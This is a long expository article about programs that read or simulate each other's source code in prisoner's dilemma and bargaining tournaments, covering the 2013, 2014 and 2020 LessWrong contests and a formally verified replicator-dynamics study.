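Cooperating in this contest gave up 1 point per game and could gain 2 by changing the opponent's move from D to C, so it was worthwhile only against opponents that would respond this way at least half the time. One would-be entrant used this principle to design a program that would estimate how likely its choice was to affect the opponent's, but didn't finish it.

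Few opponents responded to whether a program cooperated. In the reruns, about 13 of a CooperateBot's 20 opponents cooperated with it, and about 8 cooperated with selbram's constant defector. Always cooperating therefore gained the cooperation of only about five more opponents on balance, which is worth 10 points, and gave up 20 points by never defecting. A program that defects most of the time does well in such a field whether or not it reads its opponents' source code.

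Randomness itself added about one point to the random programs' average scores. A mimic that runs a coin-flipper once will get cooperation half the time, but that result doesn't predict the coin-flipper's move in the actual game. The random program can therefore earn 3 points by defecting against an opponent that cooperates because of the test. We can estimate the benefit by comparing the random programs with the constant strategies. The CooperateBots averaged 26.1 and the constant defector 36.2, so a program that mixed the two moves evenly should average about 31.1 if opponents responded only to how often it cooperated. The two coin-flippers averaged 32.0 and 32.5. By the same calculation, Sy's program should have averaged 34.1, and it averaged 35.0.

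A simulator can remove most of this advantage by running the opponent several times. A coin-flipper will cooperate in five simulations in a row only about 3% of the time. Two commenters said a test for randomness would have been worth adding if they had expected so much of it. THE BLACK KNIGHT's author suggested searching the opponent's code for the word "random".

### Luck and the weak entries

Several commenters objected that one run of a contest with random players is weak evidence of who wrote the best program. The three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28, a wider spread than the gap between first place and third. Sy's program was expected to defect in 16 of its 20 games and defected in 19, which happens about 7% of the time. The extra defections alone added 3 points to its score. With several erratic entries, one was likely to score well by chance, and a winner-take-all prize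 may have encouraged people to submit such programs.

The reruns largely settle this objection. Luck decided which defector won, since the coin-flippers fall to sixth and seventh in the reruns and Sy falls to third. But no cooperator takes their place, as Quinn's program comes first and the accidental DefectBot second.

Quinn's program beat selbram's constant defector because it cooperated with CooperateBots. This lost it one point against each of the three CooperateBots. But entries such as Watson Ladd's cooperated with any program that cooperated with CooperateBot, so they cooperated with Quinn's program, which defected against them. About ten opponents cooperated with Quinn's program and about eight with selbram's. That difference was worth 4 points, for a net gain of 1.

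A commenter raised the other objection, which is harder to answer, that the results depended heavily on which strategies people happened to submit, even uncompetitive ones. In a single round-robin, a point taken from a weak program counts as much as a point earned with a good one, and the top scorers got their points largely from weak programs.

### What more generations would have changed

If programs had multiplied in proportion to their scores, the mix of opponents would have changed quickly. The average entry earned 29.5 points in the reruns. The three CooperateBots scored more than 3 points below that, so their share would have shrunk from the start. If they were removed and nothing else changed, Quinn's average would fall to 31.1 and selbram's to 27.2. BloodyShrimp's program cooperated with the CooperateBots, so it would lose only 2 points for each one removed. Its average would fall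 to 28.4, and it would move up from fourth place to second.

Quinn's lead would not have lasted either, because it depended on programs that cooperated with it and scored nothing. As those programs disappeared, Quinn's would have scored 1 point against nearly every opponent, including its own copies. Meetings between copies matter more as a program spreads, but the 2013 rules excluded them. A coin-flipper averages 1.5 points against another coin-flipper, and Sy's program averages 1.2 against itself. A DefectBot averages 2 in a population of coin-flippers, so the random programs would have been easy to invade.

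BloodyShrimp had written a self-recognition test, although the contest never used it. If it worked, copies of BloodyShrimp's program would have earned 2 points from each other and could have spread among Quinn's programs, as FairBots spread among DefectBots. But the test seems to have relied on a particular word in the code, and after the contest BloodyShrimp told future entrants facing the same field to include that word in their programs. A defector could have included it too, and BloodyShrimp's program would then have had the same mimic problem as every partial handshake.

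One commenter predicted that a program that defects against random players would win a contest with many generations, provided it survived the early ones. That seems right for the first few generations, but once the random programs had died out, recognising them would no longer have helped. Success would then have depended on how a program played against copies of itself and the other survivors. The 2020 Darwin Game tested this with reproducing populations, and Duclaux and colleagues later applied replicator dynamics to a library of programs.

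### The 2014 contest

Mennen was disappointed with the outcome and said he would run another contest only if he could find rules that made effective programs easier to write. The following year a user called tetronian2 organised one with quite different rules. Programs written in Haskell played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per match, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program could only run its opponent, with any history and any partner it chose, and observe the resulting move, without reading the opponent's code. Each program had five seconds per round.

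Every program played every other, and the lower-scoring half was then eliminated. This continued until one program remained or the survivors tied. Tetronian2 repeated the whole tournament 1,000 times, which took care of the noise, and ranked the programs by how often they finished first. There were eleven:

| Program | Did it run its opponents? | Result in 1,000 tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| CheeseBot | yes | shared first place 968 times |
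| DavidMonRoBot | yes | shared first place 968 times |
| VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot | yes | shared first place 963 times |
| TatForTit | yes | won alone 32 times |
| SimHatingTitForTat | no | always survived the first cut, never finished first |
| SwitchBot | only after an early defection | always survived the first cut, never the second |
| TwoFacedTit | yes | survived the first cut 999 times, never finished first |
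| Pip | yes | always out at the first cut |
| SimpleTFTseerBot | yes | always out at the first cut |
| AnderBot | no | always out at the first cut |
| DefectBot | no | always out at the first cut |

Being able to simulate opponents didn't guarantee success. Pip had almost 500 dense lines of code for classifying opponents, but it was eliminated every time, along with DefectBot. When tetronian2 later tested Pip against copies of itself, it defected. SimHatingTitForTat never simulated its opponents. It played tit-for-tat as long as its opponent did, and its author noted that it had the second-highest average score in the first stage.

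Simulation did help at the end of the match. All the players knew that round 100 was the last, so a plain tit-for-tat player cannot punish a defection there. DavidMonRoBot cooperated with SimHatingTitForTat for 99 rounds, defected in the last and won 302 to 297. A program that simulates its opponent can predict such a defection. One participant described a simple strategy that punishes any past defection and, in round 98, simulates the opponent's final two moves. If either is a defection, it defects from then on. An opponent that plans to defect in the last round to gain 2 points then loses at least 4 through the earlier punishment. The top three programs all checked in some way whether a defection would be punished and cooperated if it would.

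Some simulators were also written to handle being simulated. DavidMonRoBot limited its running time to a few hundred milliseconds so that programs simulating it would not time out. TwoFacedTit ran its opponent against a mirror program. If this took more than ten milliseconds, TwoFacedTit cooperated, on the assumption that the opponent was probably simulating it. Otherwise it played tit-for-tat until the last round, when it defected.

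Such programs depend on how fast the computer is running at the time. While preparing an entry, one participant wrote a simple test opponent that beat one of the supplied sample programs 500 to 0 for no good reason. The tournament code mishandled timeouts when one simulation ran inside another, and even with the proposed fix, some outcomes still depended on which process finished first.

### Why an unexploited program came third

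According to the match records, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot defected against TatForTit in the first round, both programs defected in the other 99, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot won 104 to 99. Each would have scored 300 if both had always cooperated, so each lost about 200 points. V_V, who wrote VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, had at first mistakenly thought that TatForTit exploited it.

This explains nearly all of its failures. The scores around the first cut were close, and in 32 tournaments TatForTit survived in its place and went on to win. In four more, both survived and then ruined each other's scores in the next stage. In the remaining failure, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot unexpectedly defected against TwoFacedTit in round 43, and the two never recovered. Participants suspected that a processing delay caused the defection.

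V_V found that only programs that used random moves had ever exploited it, and thought it might be an equilibrium strategy for a match between two players. It seemed odd that such a strategy could fail to win, and V_V suggested that games with more than two players need not have an equilibrium. Another participant corrected this, since every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one if players may randomise. The participant added that the oddity was trivial, because DefectBot is a best reply to itself, and so also an equilibrium strategy for two players, yet it did terribly.

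In an equilibrium, each strategy is a best response to the others, so two players who choose strategies from different equilibria may do badly. To show how much equilibria can differ, the participant described one in which the first program defects for 80 rounds and cooperates in the last 20 only if the second has cooperated until then. The second program cooperates for 80 rounds and defects for the last 20. They earn 400 and 100, and neither can do better against that opponent. V_V replied that the natural equilibrium to expect is a symmetric one in which both earn 300. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle which of the many programs that earn 300 against themselves will also earn 300 against each other.

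VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot and TatForTit each always cooperate with their own copies. In a population containing only these two, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot would take over if it started with more than about 49% of the population and disappear if it started with less. They are competing conventions, like two CliqueBots with different code, although neither author intended that.

The elimination rule created a different problem by rewarding programs for finishing ahead of others. TatForTit defected against CheeseBot in round 98 and beat it 298 to 293. Both would have earned 300 by cooperating throughout, so TatForTit gave up 2 points to lower CheeseBot's score by 7, which eliminated CheeseBot. CheeseBot's author complained that the move would be stupid in the prisoner's dilemma itself. It would also be a mistake under replicator dynamics in a large population, where a program hardly gains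 from harming one opponent.

### Bad tests and bad readings

The 2013 contest is not clear evidence that conditional cooperation fails outside theory, because several entries failed to check their opponents as intended. Nshepperd's program crashed, and selbram's check rejected everyone. The last-placed entry, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, searched the opponent's text for words such as "quine" and "eval" and cooperated with DefectBot because it found none.

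Some of that difficulty is unavoidable. A commenter cited Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly decide any nontrivial question about behaviour for every possible program. A program can still be viable if it can analyse some opponents and defects against the rest, as DupocBot does when it finds no proof. One would-be entrant planned to treat unfamiliar language features as defection. BloodyShrimp replied that in a field with many near-mimics this would cause too many mutual defections to win. The commenter who cited Rice's theorem proposed two ways around it. Programs could be allowed to run their opponents but not read them, which is close to the rule tetronian2 adopted. Alternatively, authors could attach machine-checked proofs about what their programs do, so that skill at reading code would matter less.

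The 2014 results look much more cooperative, but we can't conclude from them that sandboxing solved the problem, because that contest also used repeated rounds. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation over many rounds without any simulation, and DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well against the same entrants.

Other 2013 entries analyzed their opponents correctly but tested for the wrong behavior. Ladd's program checked how its opponent treated CooperateBot. Quinn's program did cooperate with CooperateBot, so better analysis would have led to the same answer and the same loss. FairBot would have checked how Quinn's program treated FairBot itself, and would have defected.

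Reading opponents' source code well would not have gained much in 2013. If about five opponents responded to cooperation, a program that identified them and cooperated only with them would have earned 2 points from each instead of 1, about 5 points more in total than a constant defector, for an average of 41. An entrant who expected such a field had little reason to spend days writing a proof search or a careful simulator when a random number generator took one line of code.

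## The 2020 Darwin Game

In October 2020, a LessWrong user called lsusr ran a contest in which programs could read one another's source code and also multiplied according to their scores. The rules appeared in *The Darwin Game* (2020). Each entry began with 100 copies, and there were 54 entries, so the population was 5,400. Twenty-one of the entries were deliberately simple "silly" programs, nearly all of which lsusr had added to liven up the early rounds. (Calculations are original unless they carry someone's name.)

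### A game about dividing five points

In each round, copies met in random pairs and played a match of 100 turns. On each turn, both programs chose a whole number from 0 to 5 at the same time. Each program earned its own number in points if the two numbers added up to 5 or less, and otherwise neither earned anything. Two programs could earn 250 points each per match by alternating between 2 and 3, with one playing 2 while the other played 3.

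lsusr called this a variation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but a commenter pointed out that it is really the Nash bargaining game, in which two players each demand part of a fixed sum. Serious entries mostly played 2 or 3, which gives these payoffs:

| Row player | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|
| plays 2 | 2 | 2 |
| plays 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best reply, so a FairBot loses nothing by defecting against a DefectBot. In the Darwin Game, 3 is the best reply to 2, but 2 is the best reply to 3. A program that punishes 3 by answering with 3 therefore gives up 2 points to stop its opponent from earning 3. Participants called giving in to an attacker "folding". Folding scores better on that turn, but it helps the attacker multiply.

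lsusr also gave copies of the same program 2.5 points each per turn whenever they met, without making them play. One reason was practical. lsusr had promised to write programs for people who couldn't code, and didn't want to implement a homemade recognition scheme for each of them. The other was that lsusr thought it good design to reward early aggression. Several participants objected that an entry with a big early lead would simply win.

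The award also removed a limit on attackers. Suppose that some programs always play 3 and the rest always play 2. Without the award, the attackers earn nothing from one another, so they stop gaining ground once they make up a third of the population. With it, they earn 2.5 points against their own kind and 3 against the others, while the programs that play 2 earn 2.5 against their own kind and 2 against attackers. The attackers are then half a point ahead in any mixture. Zvi Mowshowitz had noted in *The Darwin Pregame* that attackers beat folders, the programs that give in to them, at any ratio, while the larger side wins between attackers and programs that resist them.

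After each round, an entry's share of all the points became its share of the next round's population. This works like the replicator equation in discrete steps, and even a small weakness quickly shrinks an entry's share. One participant calculated that if a program with a tenth of the population scores 200 per match while everyone else scores 250, its share falls by about 18% in one round. After ten rounds, it is down to about 1.2%. There was no mutation, so no new programs could enter after the start. Programs had access to the current round number and could change their behaviour as the contest went on.

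### The CloneBot alliance

Mowshowitz had played a Darwin Game in 2001, without access to source code. A group of players agreed to recognise each other by opening with 2, 0 and 2, to cooperate among themselves and to play 3 against everyone else. Three of them gave the signal but also cooperated with outsiders. In the first round those three grew from 100 to about 130, while the loyal members fell to about 98 and later died out.

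A participant called Vanilla_cabs thought that reading source code would make such an agreement enforceable. Every member would submit CloneBot, which checked whether its opponent had the same code. Each member could also add a private section with their own strategy. The check ignored this section's contents but ensured that it could only take over in round 90. By then the clones should have eliminated everyone else, and the members could compete among themselves.

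Two CloneBots still had to settle which would play 3 first. They compared their private sections and combined the result with the round number, so both reached the same answer before the first turn, and the same program didn't get the advantage every round. They could then alternate 2 and 3 without wasting a turn. Most other cooperative programs had to settle the order by trial and error, and earned nothing whenever both played 3.

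Until round 10, CloneBot was fairly mild towards outsiders and often backed down when both sides had played 3. It then became steadily more aggressive until round 60. A member had suggested this schedule so that the clones could collect points from cooperative outsiders while the clones were few, and drive those outsiders to extinction once the clones were numerous.

A participant called Measure objected that everyone would prefer the alliance not to exist, but that once it did, each person was better off joining. If it succeeded, its members would be back to competing with each other. Measure called this a bad equilibrium and asked how surprised people would be if someone got past the code check. Vanilla_cabs replied that the rules allowed coordination and that others might be forming alliances in secret.

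Ten people joined. Eight submitted CloneBots, which made up 15% of the starting population, and one submitted nothing. The tenth, who used the name Multicore, submitted a mimic.

### The mimic inside the alliance

Because of the private sections, CloneBot could not use CliqueBot's test, which requires an opponent to be an exact copy. It had to distinguish a program's shared parts from its private ones, and a mimic could try to exploit that step.

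As precautions, Vanilla_cabs let only members see the code and left a flaw in an early version to find out who would report it. Of the three or so members who saw that version, only Lanrian reported it. At least three of the ten members looked for a way to cheat. One of them, Taleuntum, planned to use a flaw in an early version and became a loyal member only after Vanilla_cabs fixed it.

Multicore asked to join after hearing that the code would not be public, then spent more than eight hours looking for a way around the final check. The check and the Python interpreter divided text into lines slightly differently, and Multicore used this to write EarlyBirdMimicBot, a program whose text passed the check but which ran different instructions. It is a mimic in the sense that it passes another group's test, whereas the MimicBots of the 2013 contest ran their opponents and copied the result.

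EarlyBirdMimicBot gained its advantage by cooperating with outsiders while the clones fought them. The clones did not attack it because they identified it as a clone. It also cooperated with the clones, and would have continued until round 90, whereas Robson's mimic gets ahead by defecting against the programs it deceives.

Suppose that clones make up 50% of the population, mimics 10% and outsiders 40%. Clones and outsiders earn 1.5 per turn against each other, and everyone earns 2.5 otherwise. The mimics then average 2.5, the clones 2.1 and the outsiders 2.0. After one round the outsiders have fallen to 38.1% and the clones are still at 50%, so the mimics gain everything the outsiders lose and grow to 11.9%. In this example the clones outscore the outsiders only if they outnumber them, so an alliance that turns aggressive while it is outnumbered shrinks faster than its enemies.

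Multicore also recruited two people who had no time to write serious entries. They submitted programs that would let EarlyBirdMimicBot earn 298 points to their 202 if it opened with the right moves. Both programs were gone by round 7, so they could help only at the beginning.

### Programs that ran their opponents

Within a day of the announcement, Zack M. Davis wrote a simulator called AbstractSpyTreeBot and published its code. It extracted the opponent's program from the source code, ran it to predict the next move, and chose its demand accordingly. This worked very well against most of the silly programs. Against programs it could not run, it used a mix of simple rules such as tit-for-tat. It was easy to exploit because it made a low demand when it predicted a high one. Davis acknowledged that a program always playing 5 could destroy it.

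Measure found another way to exploit AbstractSpyTreeBot. When AbstractSpyTreeBot ran MeasureBot's code to predict its move, that code altered AbstractSpyTreeBot to play 0 for the rest of the match. MeasureBot still opened with 2 or 3 because it could not detect whether the attack had worked. After its opponent played 0 repeatedly, it moved up to 5 and took nearly all the points. Measure had been able to test the attack because Davis had published the simulator.

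According to a comment on the first two rounds of *The Darwin Game* (2020), MeasureBot started strongly mainly because of how it handled the silly programs. The attack mattered less, since AbstractSpyTreeBot was only one opponent in 54. If an opponent had played the same low number three times in a row, MeasureBot played as though it would continue and took the rest of the five points. It folded to programs that always played 3, but only until round 10. From round 100 it no longer let any opponent outscore it.

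Many participants were afraid to simulate other programs. If a program used too much computing time, lsusr would disqualify it and restart the contest without it, so an opponent could eliminate a simulator by trapping it in an endless loop. Taleuntum wrote a program to crash simulators, decided not to submit it, and told the alliance that it was already in the contest. Lanrian believed this and said afterwards that the claim might have stopped an entry that used simulation. No program in the contest crashed a simulator.

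Multicore was so cautious that EarlyBirdMimicBot ran only opponents whose code contained at most two opening parentheses. Every entry needed two to define its basic functions, so a program that passed this test had none left for calling anything dangerous. Only the two recruited helpers passed. One other simple program failed because it contained an unnecessary pair of parentheses.

Mowshowitz had hoped that simulators would reward an opponent for being easy to predict. His entry, BendBot, made no random moves and didn't read its opponent's code, so it was safe to run. But lsusr coded it and the other non-programmers' entries in Hy, a dialect of Lisp. Both simulators could run only ordinary Python, so they couldn't simulate these entries, which would have been the most useful ones to simulate.

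### The official run

lsusr announced the result in the conclusion of *The Darwin Game* (2020). EarlyBirdMimicBot won outright, and its last rival died in round 1,208. Most of the other entries had gone long before that:

| End of round | Entries left | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| start | 54 | all equal, at 1.9% each |
| 20 | 28 | MeasureBot |
| 40 | 23 | EarlyBirdMimicBot |
| 50 | 12 | EarlyBirdMimicBot |
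| 100 | 7 | EarlyBirdMimicBot |
| 500 | 3 | EarlyBirdMimicBot |
| 1,208 | 1 | EarlyBirdMimicBot, at 100% |

In the early rounds, programs grew fastest by taking points from those that played badly. A program that always plays 0 gives 500 points to any opponent that answers with 5, twice as much as a cooperative match. When it is one opponent in 54, this adds 4.6 points to the exploiting program's average score, which gives that program about 2% more copies in the next round. The program that always played 0 was gone by round 2, but the extra copies kept multiplying. Eighteen of the 21 silly programs were extinct by round 18.

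Folding also scored well early on, because the starting population contained attackers and programs that behaved erratically. Silly 2 Bot, which always played 2, outlasted 28 other entries, including AbstractSpyTreeBot. It was eliminated in round 28, after most of the attackers that made folding worthwhile had disappeared. By then, programs that could alternate 2 and 3 scored 2.5 against each other, while Silly 2 Bot never scored more than 2 against anything except its own copies. An entry that always played 3 had been eliminated in round 8, once the programs that folded to it became scarce.

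The clones became more aggressive as the number of easily exploited opponents fell. All eight went extinct between rounds 43 and 49, long before their members' private strategies could take effect. Two members had planned for that stage with a second, secret alliance. Their programs would have kept recognising each other after the truce, and in round 150 one would have played 0 so that the other could take all 5 points.

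These were the last entries to survive:

| Place | Entry | Died in round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EarlyBirdMimicBot (Multicore) | – |
| 2 | CooperateBot (Insub) | 1,208 |
| 3 | BendBot (Mowshowitz) | 579 |
| 4, shared | MeasureBot (Measure) | 436 |
| 4, shared | SimplePatternFinderBot | 436 |
| 6 | LiamGoddard | 172 |
| 7 | BeauBot | 109 |

Insub wrote CooperateBot to settle into even splits as quickly as possible. It didn't read source code and, despite its name, wasn't a naive cooperator. It opened with 2, then chose at random between the higher of the two previous moves and 5 minus that number. Once the two moves added up to 5, it copied its opponent's last move, so the two programs swapped moves every turn.

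By this stage, nearly every match was cooperative, and the automatic award for meeting a copy became decisive. Mowshowitz explained that once everyone cooperates, the entry with the largest share wins. Suppose two programs waste an opening turn or two working out who goes first, so each scores 247 against the other but 250 against its own copies. The more common program meets its own copies more often and earns slightly more. If it starts with 60% of the population, it needs about 530 rounds to reach 99%. Although both programs are cooperative, they are competing conventions, and the one that did better against the weak programs has the advantage.

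EarlyBirdMimicBot needed to cooperate with both the clones and outsiders. Doing so gave it the largest share by round 40, and the award for meeting copies then worked in its favour. Simulation contributed almost nothing, as Multicore conceded after reading the other entries' code. Multicore thought a less cautious simulator would have taken the lead sooner but made a complete victory less likely, because it would have cooperated perfectly with one or two predictable programs, which might then have survived indefinitely.

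### How much depended on bugs and particular entries

lsusr ran the contest two more times by mistake. In the first of these runs, which lsusr named the Mutant Game, the software had two bugs. It told programs that their own previous move was their opponent's, and it told them in every round that the contest had just begun. The clones therefore never became aggressive and their truce never ended.

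The clones did far better than in the official run. By round 10 they had grown from 15% to more than half of the population. In round 30, according to *The Mutant Game*, they held 4,361 of the 5,399 places (81%), EarlyBirdMimicBot held 1,013 (19%), and three other entries had 25 between them. *The Mutant Game* also reports that the last outsider died in round 46.

The bugs probably hurt the outsiders more than the CloneBots because the outsiders had to coordinate by reacting to each other's moves, which the software reported incorrectly. CloneBots used source code to determine which of them would go first. The bugs spoiled their even splits, so one always got 300 points and the other 200, but together they still collected all 500 available points. Coordinating in advance from source code is useful when programs cannot reliably observe each other's moves.

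EarlyBirdMimicBot lost its main advantage once the outsiders were gone. It then met only clones, and the result of each match depended on which of the two bots the faulty software happened to favour. It died out in round 243, and Taleuntum's CloneBot won two rounds later.

The second accidental run, from which lsusr had wrongly disqualified AbstractSpyTreeBot, began much like the official one, with MeasureBot in the lead. The clones had lost some ground by round 20. In the comments on that stage of *The Darwin Game*, Multicore predicted that the clones' growing hostility would hurt them more than their opponents because there were too few of them. The last clone died in round 60. *The Darwin Game* lists four entries left when lsusr stopped the run at round 500: EarlyBirdMimicBot, BendBot, MeasureBot and LiamGoddard.

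MeasureBot lasted longer in that run than in the official one, which surprised some participants because it had no AbstractSpyTreeBot to exploit. The clones died earlier when AbstractSpyTreeBot was present, which doesn't fit one participant's suggestion that it might indirectly help EarlyBirdMimicBot by keeping them alive longer. With only one run of each kind, the difference between the runs may also be due to chance. lsusr described the later rounds as a random walk in which small populations died out by bad luck.

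Before the official result, Taleuntum simulated a much smaller field of eight programs for 160 rounds. The simulation ended with EarlyBirdMimicBot and two CloneBots in roughly equal numbers. The clones had few outsiders to fight, and the mimic's early lead seemed to disappear once the simple programs and other outsiders had died out. This agrees with the Mutant Game, although each result comes from a single run.

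A mimic did best when the clones were fighting a large group of cooperative outsiders, and did no better than a clone when the outsiders disappeared early. BendBot survived to round 500 in two of the runs, which also suggests that a program could do well without reading source code, as long as the software reported its opponents' moves correctly. In the Mutant Game, BendBot was extinct by round 23 and Insub's CooperateBot by round 15.

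The automatic award makes it hard to tell how these programs would fare elsewhere. It let every entry cooperate with its own copies from the start, and achieving that cooperation is the problem CliqueBot and FairBot are designed to solve. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if copies had to work out who would play 3 first. He thought several entries would then be more likely to survive together, since two different programs might coordinate better than two identical ones. He also asked what would happen without the silly programs or the recruited helpers. Multicore wondered who would have won if EarlyBirdMimicBot had not been entered, and guessed that the best single addition to the field would have been another mimic with MeasureBot's opening.

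## Replicator dynamics on a library of formally verified programs

The results of the LessWrong tournaments depended partly on bugs, lucky moves and wrong guesses about the other entrants. Duclaux and colleagues remove all three. They prove what each program in a small library does against every other, then put the resulting payoffs into the replicator equation. What remains is the choice of programs and how common each one is at the start, and they vary both. (Calculations are original unless they carry someone's name.)

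### The eight programs

The main library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and five others:

- **TitForTatBot** runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. Despite its name, it plays a single round.
- **DBot** runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent did.
- **OBot** cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
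- **EBot** defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with the others if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move.
- **CupodBot** is DupocBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects.

Some of these programs come from the 2013 contest. DBot, EBot and OBot appear to be the entries Mennen labelled D, E and O, submitted by skepsci, Devin Bayer and caa respectively. Those entries came 20th, 10th and 8th of 21 in the reruns. In the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, one entrant admits they noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but left it that way. DBot also cooperates with DefectBot and defects against itself. TitForTatBot follows the same rule as Watson Ladd's entry.

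In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim −1. The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column, and its average if all eight are equally common:

| | Coop. | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
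| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| EBot | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.88 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.88 |

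### Proving the outcomes

To produce this table, Duclaux and colleagues prove what each program would do instead of running it, because DupocBot's search through all proofs up to a useful length would take far too long. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Since Lean checks the proofs, it doesn't matter who wrote them, but readers still have to trust an existing library of formal logic and ten definitions, such as that of proof length.

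One of the new results shows what DupocBot and CupodBot do when they meet, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, because the proof system treats the two moves symmetrically. CupodBot is DupocBot with C and D swapped, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates.

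*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a similar project in Lean with nine programs. People wrote the proofs for all 45 pairings, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of them again without help.

The table's results for DupocBot against DBot and EBot depend on an open question about proof length, which also affects how the bounded PrudentBot behaves. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and DupocBot does so because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot would therefore have to show, within its length limit, that a search with the same limit finds nothing. Nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough. The table assumes that it isn't, so DupocBot defects and earns 3 while DBot cooperates. If the proof does fit, both cooperate and earn 2. The same applies to EBot.

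### Where the populations end up

Duclaux and colleagues list the equilibria of the game in which each player picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random. They find three groups. Within each group, every equilibrium is a blend of the mixtures shown here:

| Group | Mixtures | Mutual cooperation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot alone; 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot; 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 DupocBot; 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot | 100% | 2 |
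| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot alone; 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 0% | 0 |

The two-thirds share of CooperateBots in the first group is DefectBot's invasion threshold. For these payoffs, the threshold derived earlier is (R − P)/(T − P) = (2 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. In a population of two thirds CooperateBots and one third DupocBots, a DefectBot earns 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as everyone else.

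The group has a second boundary, beyond which OBot can invade. OBot earns 3 from a TitForTatBot, 2 from a CooperateBot and nothing from a DupocBot, so it averages more than 2 when TitForTatBots are more than twice as common as DupocBots. A population of the three cooperative programs is therefore an equilibrium as long as it stays within both boundaries. Every such population is at least one ninth DupocBots, but neither of the other two programs is necessary.

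To find out which equilibrium a population reaches, Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every possible division into eight shares equally likely. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share of at least 15%:

| Survivors | Runs |
|---|---|
| DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
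| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| DupocBot and CooperateBot | 7 |

The payoff table explains much of this. Only five entries in it are higher than DupocBot's payoff against the same opponent. DefectBot, DBot and EBot do better against CooperateBot, OBot does better against TitForTatBot, and CooperateBot does better against OBot. Three of those five entries belong to programs that lose heavily elsewhere or earn nothing against their own copies.

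DupocBot can invade the other two groups of equilibria. In the partly cooperative mixture, a rare DupocBot earns 1.5, the same as the residents, but DupocBots spread because they earn 2 from each other while the residents average only 0.83 against them. DupocBots also spread among DefectBots, as FairBots did earlier.

### Two programs that target particular cooperators

To check whether the result depended on the library, Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations with three others. Without CupodBot, every population still reached full cooperation. In another library, they added two "troll" programs to the original eight. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, and DupocTrollBot cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. With both included, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. Of the 25 that didn't, 23 were still in full defection when the simulation stopped.

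DupocTrollBot helps DefectBot by cooperating with it, so that DefectBot earns 3, and by defecting against DupocBot, so that DupocBot earns 0. In a population of only DupocBots, DefectBots and DupocTrollBots, with shares f, d and s, a DupocBot earns 2f and a DefectBot earns 3s. DefectBots therefore grow faster than DupocBots whenever there are more than two thirds as many DupocTrollBots as DupocBots.

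DupocTrollBot is like the "supporters" that Levine and Pesendorfer expected to disappear before any defector could profit from them, but here both are present from the start. DupocTrollBots lose a point to every DefectBot they meet, so they die out once DefectBots are common. By then, DupocBots may be extremely rare.

Those 23 populations had not fully settled. When nearly all the other programs are DefectBots or OBots, DupocBots earn a payoff only from each other, so their share f grows at a rate of about 2f², and recovery takes about 1/(2f) units of time. The simulations ran for up to a billion units, so the DupocBots' share must have fallen to around one in two billion or less. They would eventually recover under the replicator equation, but in a real population of a million programs, the last DupocBot would have died long before their share fell that low.

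The last library also included CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and CIMCIC's mirror image. CIMCIC makes the same moves as DupocBot against all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognise CIMCIC, so it cooperates with it. Every population reached full cooperation again, with CIMCIC and DupocBot both surviving. CIMCIC therefore protected cooperation against a program that targeted DupocBot. A natural next test would be to add a troll that targets CIMCIC as well.

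Duclaux and colleagues justify keeping the library small on the grounds that adding a strictly dominated program (one that always earns less than some alternative) leaves the equilibria unchanged. That is true, but such a program may still affect which equilibrium a population reaches. DupocTrollBot is nearly strictly dominated. It never earns more than CooperateBot against any program in the ten-program library, and it earns less against DupocBot. Even so, adding the trolls left some populations in defection.

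In the repeated game, a strategy's success also depends on the field of opponents, and much more strongly. *A new preprint* (2025) describes a tournament between all the strategies in a library of more than 250. The best performer from Axelrod's second tournament came only 16th, and almost all of the top fifteen were trained with reinforcement learning.

### The other assumption about proof length

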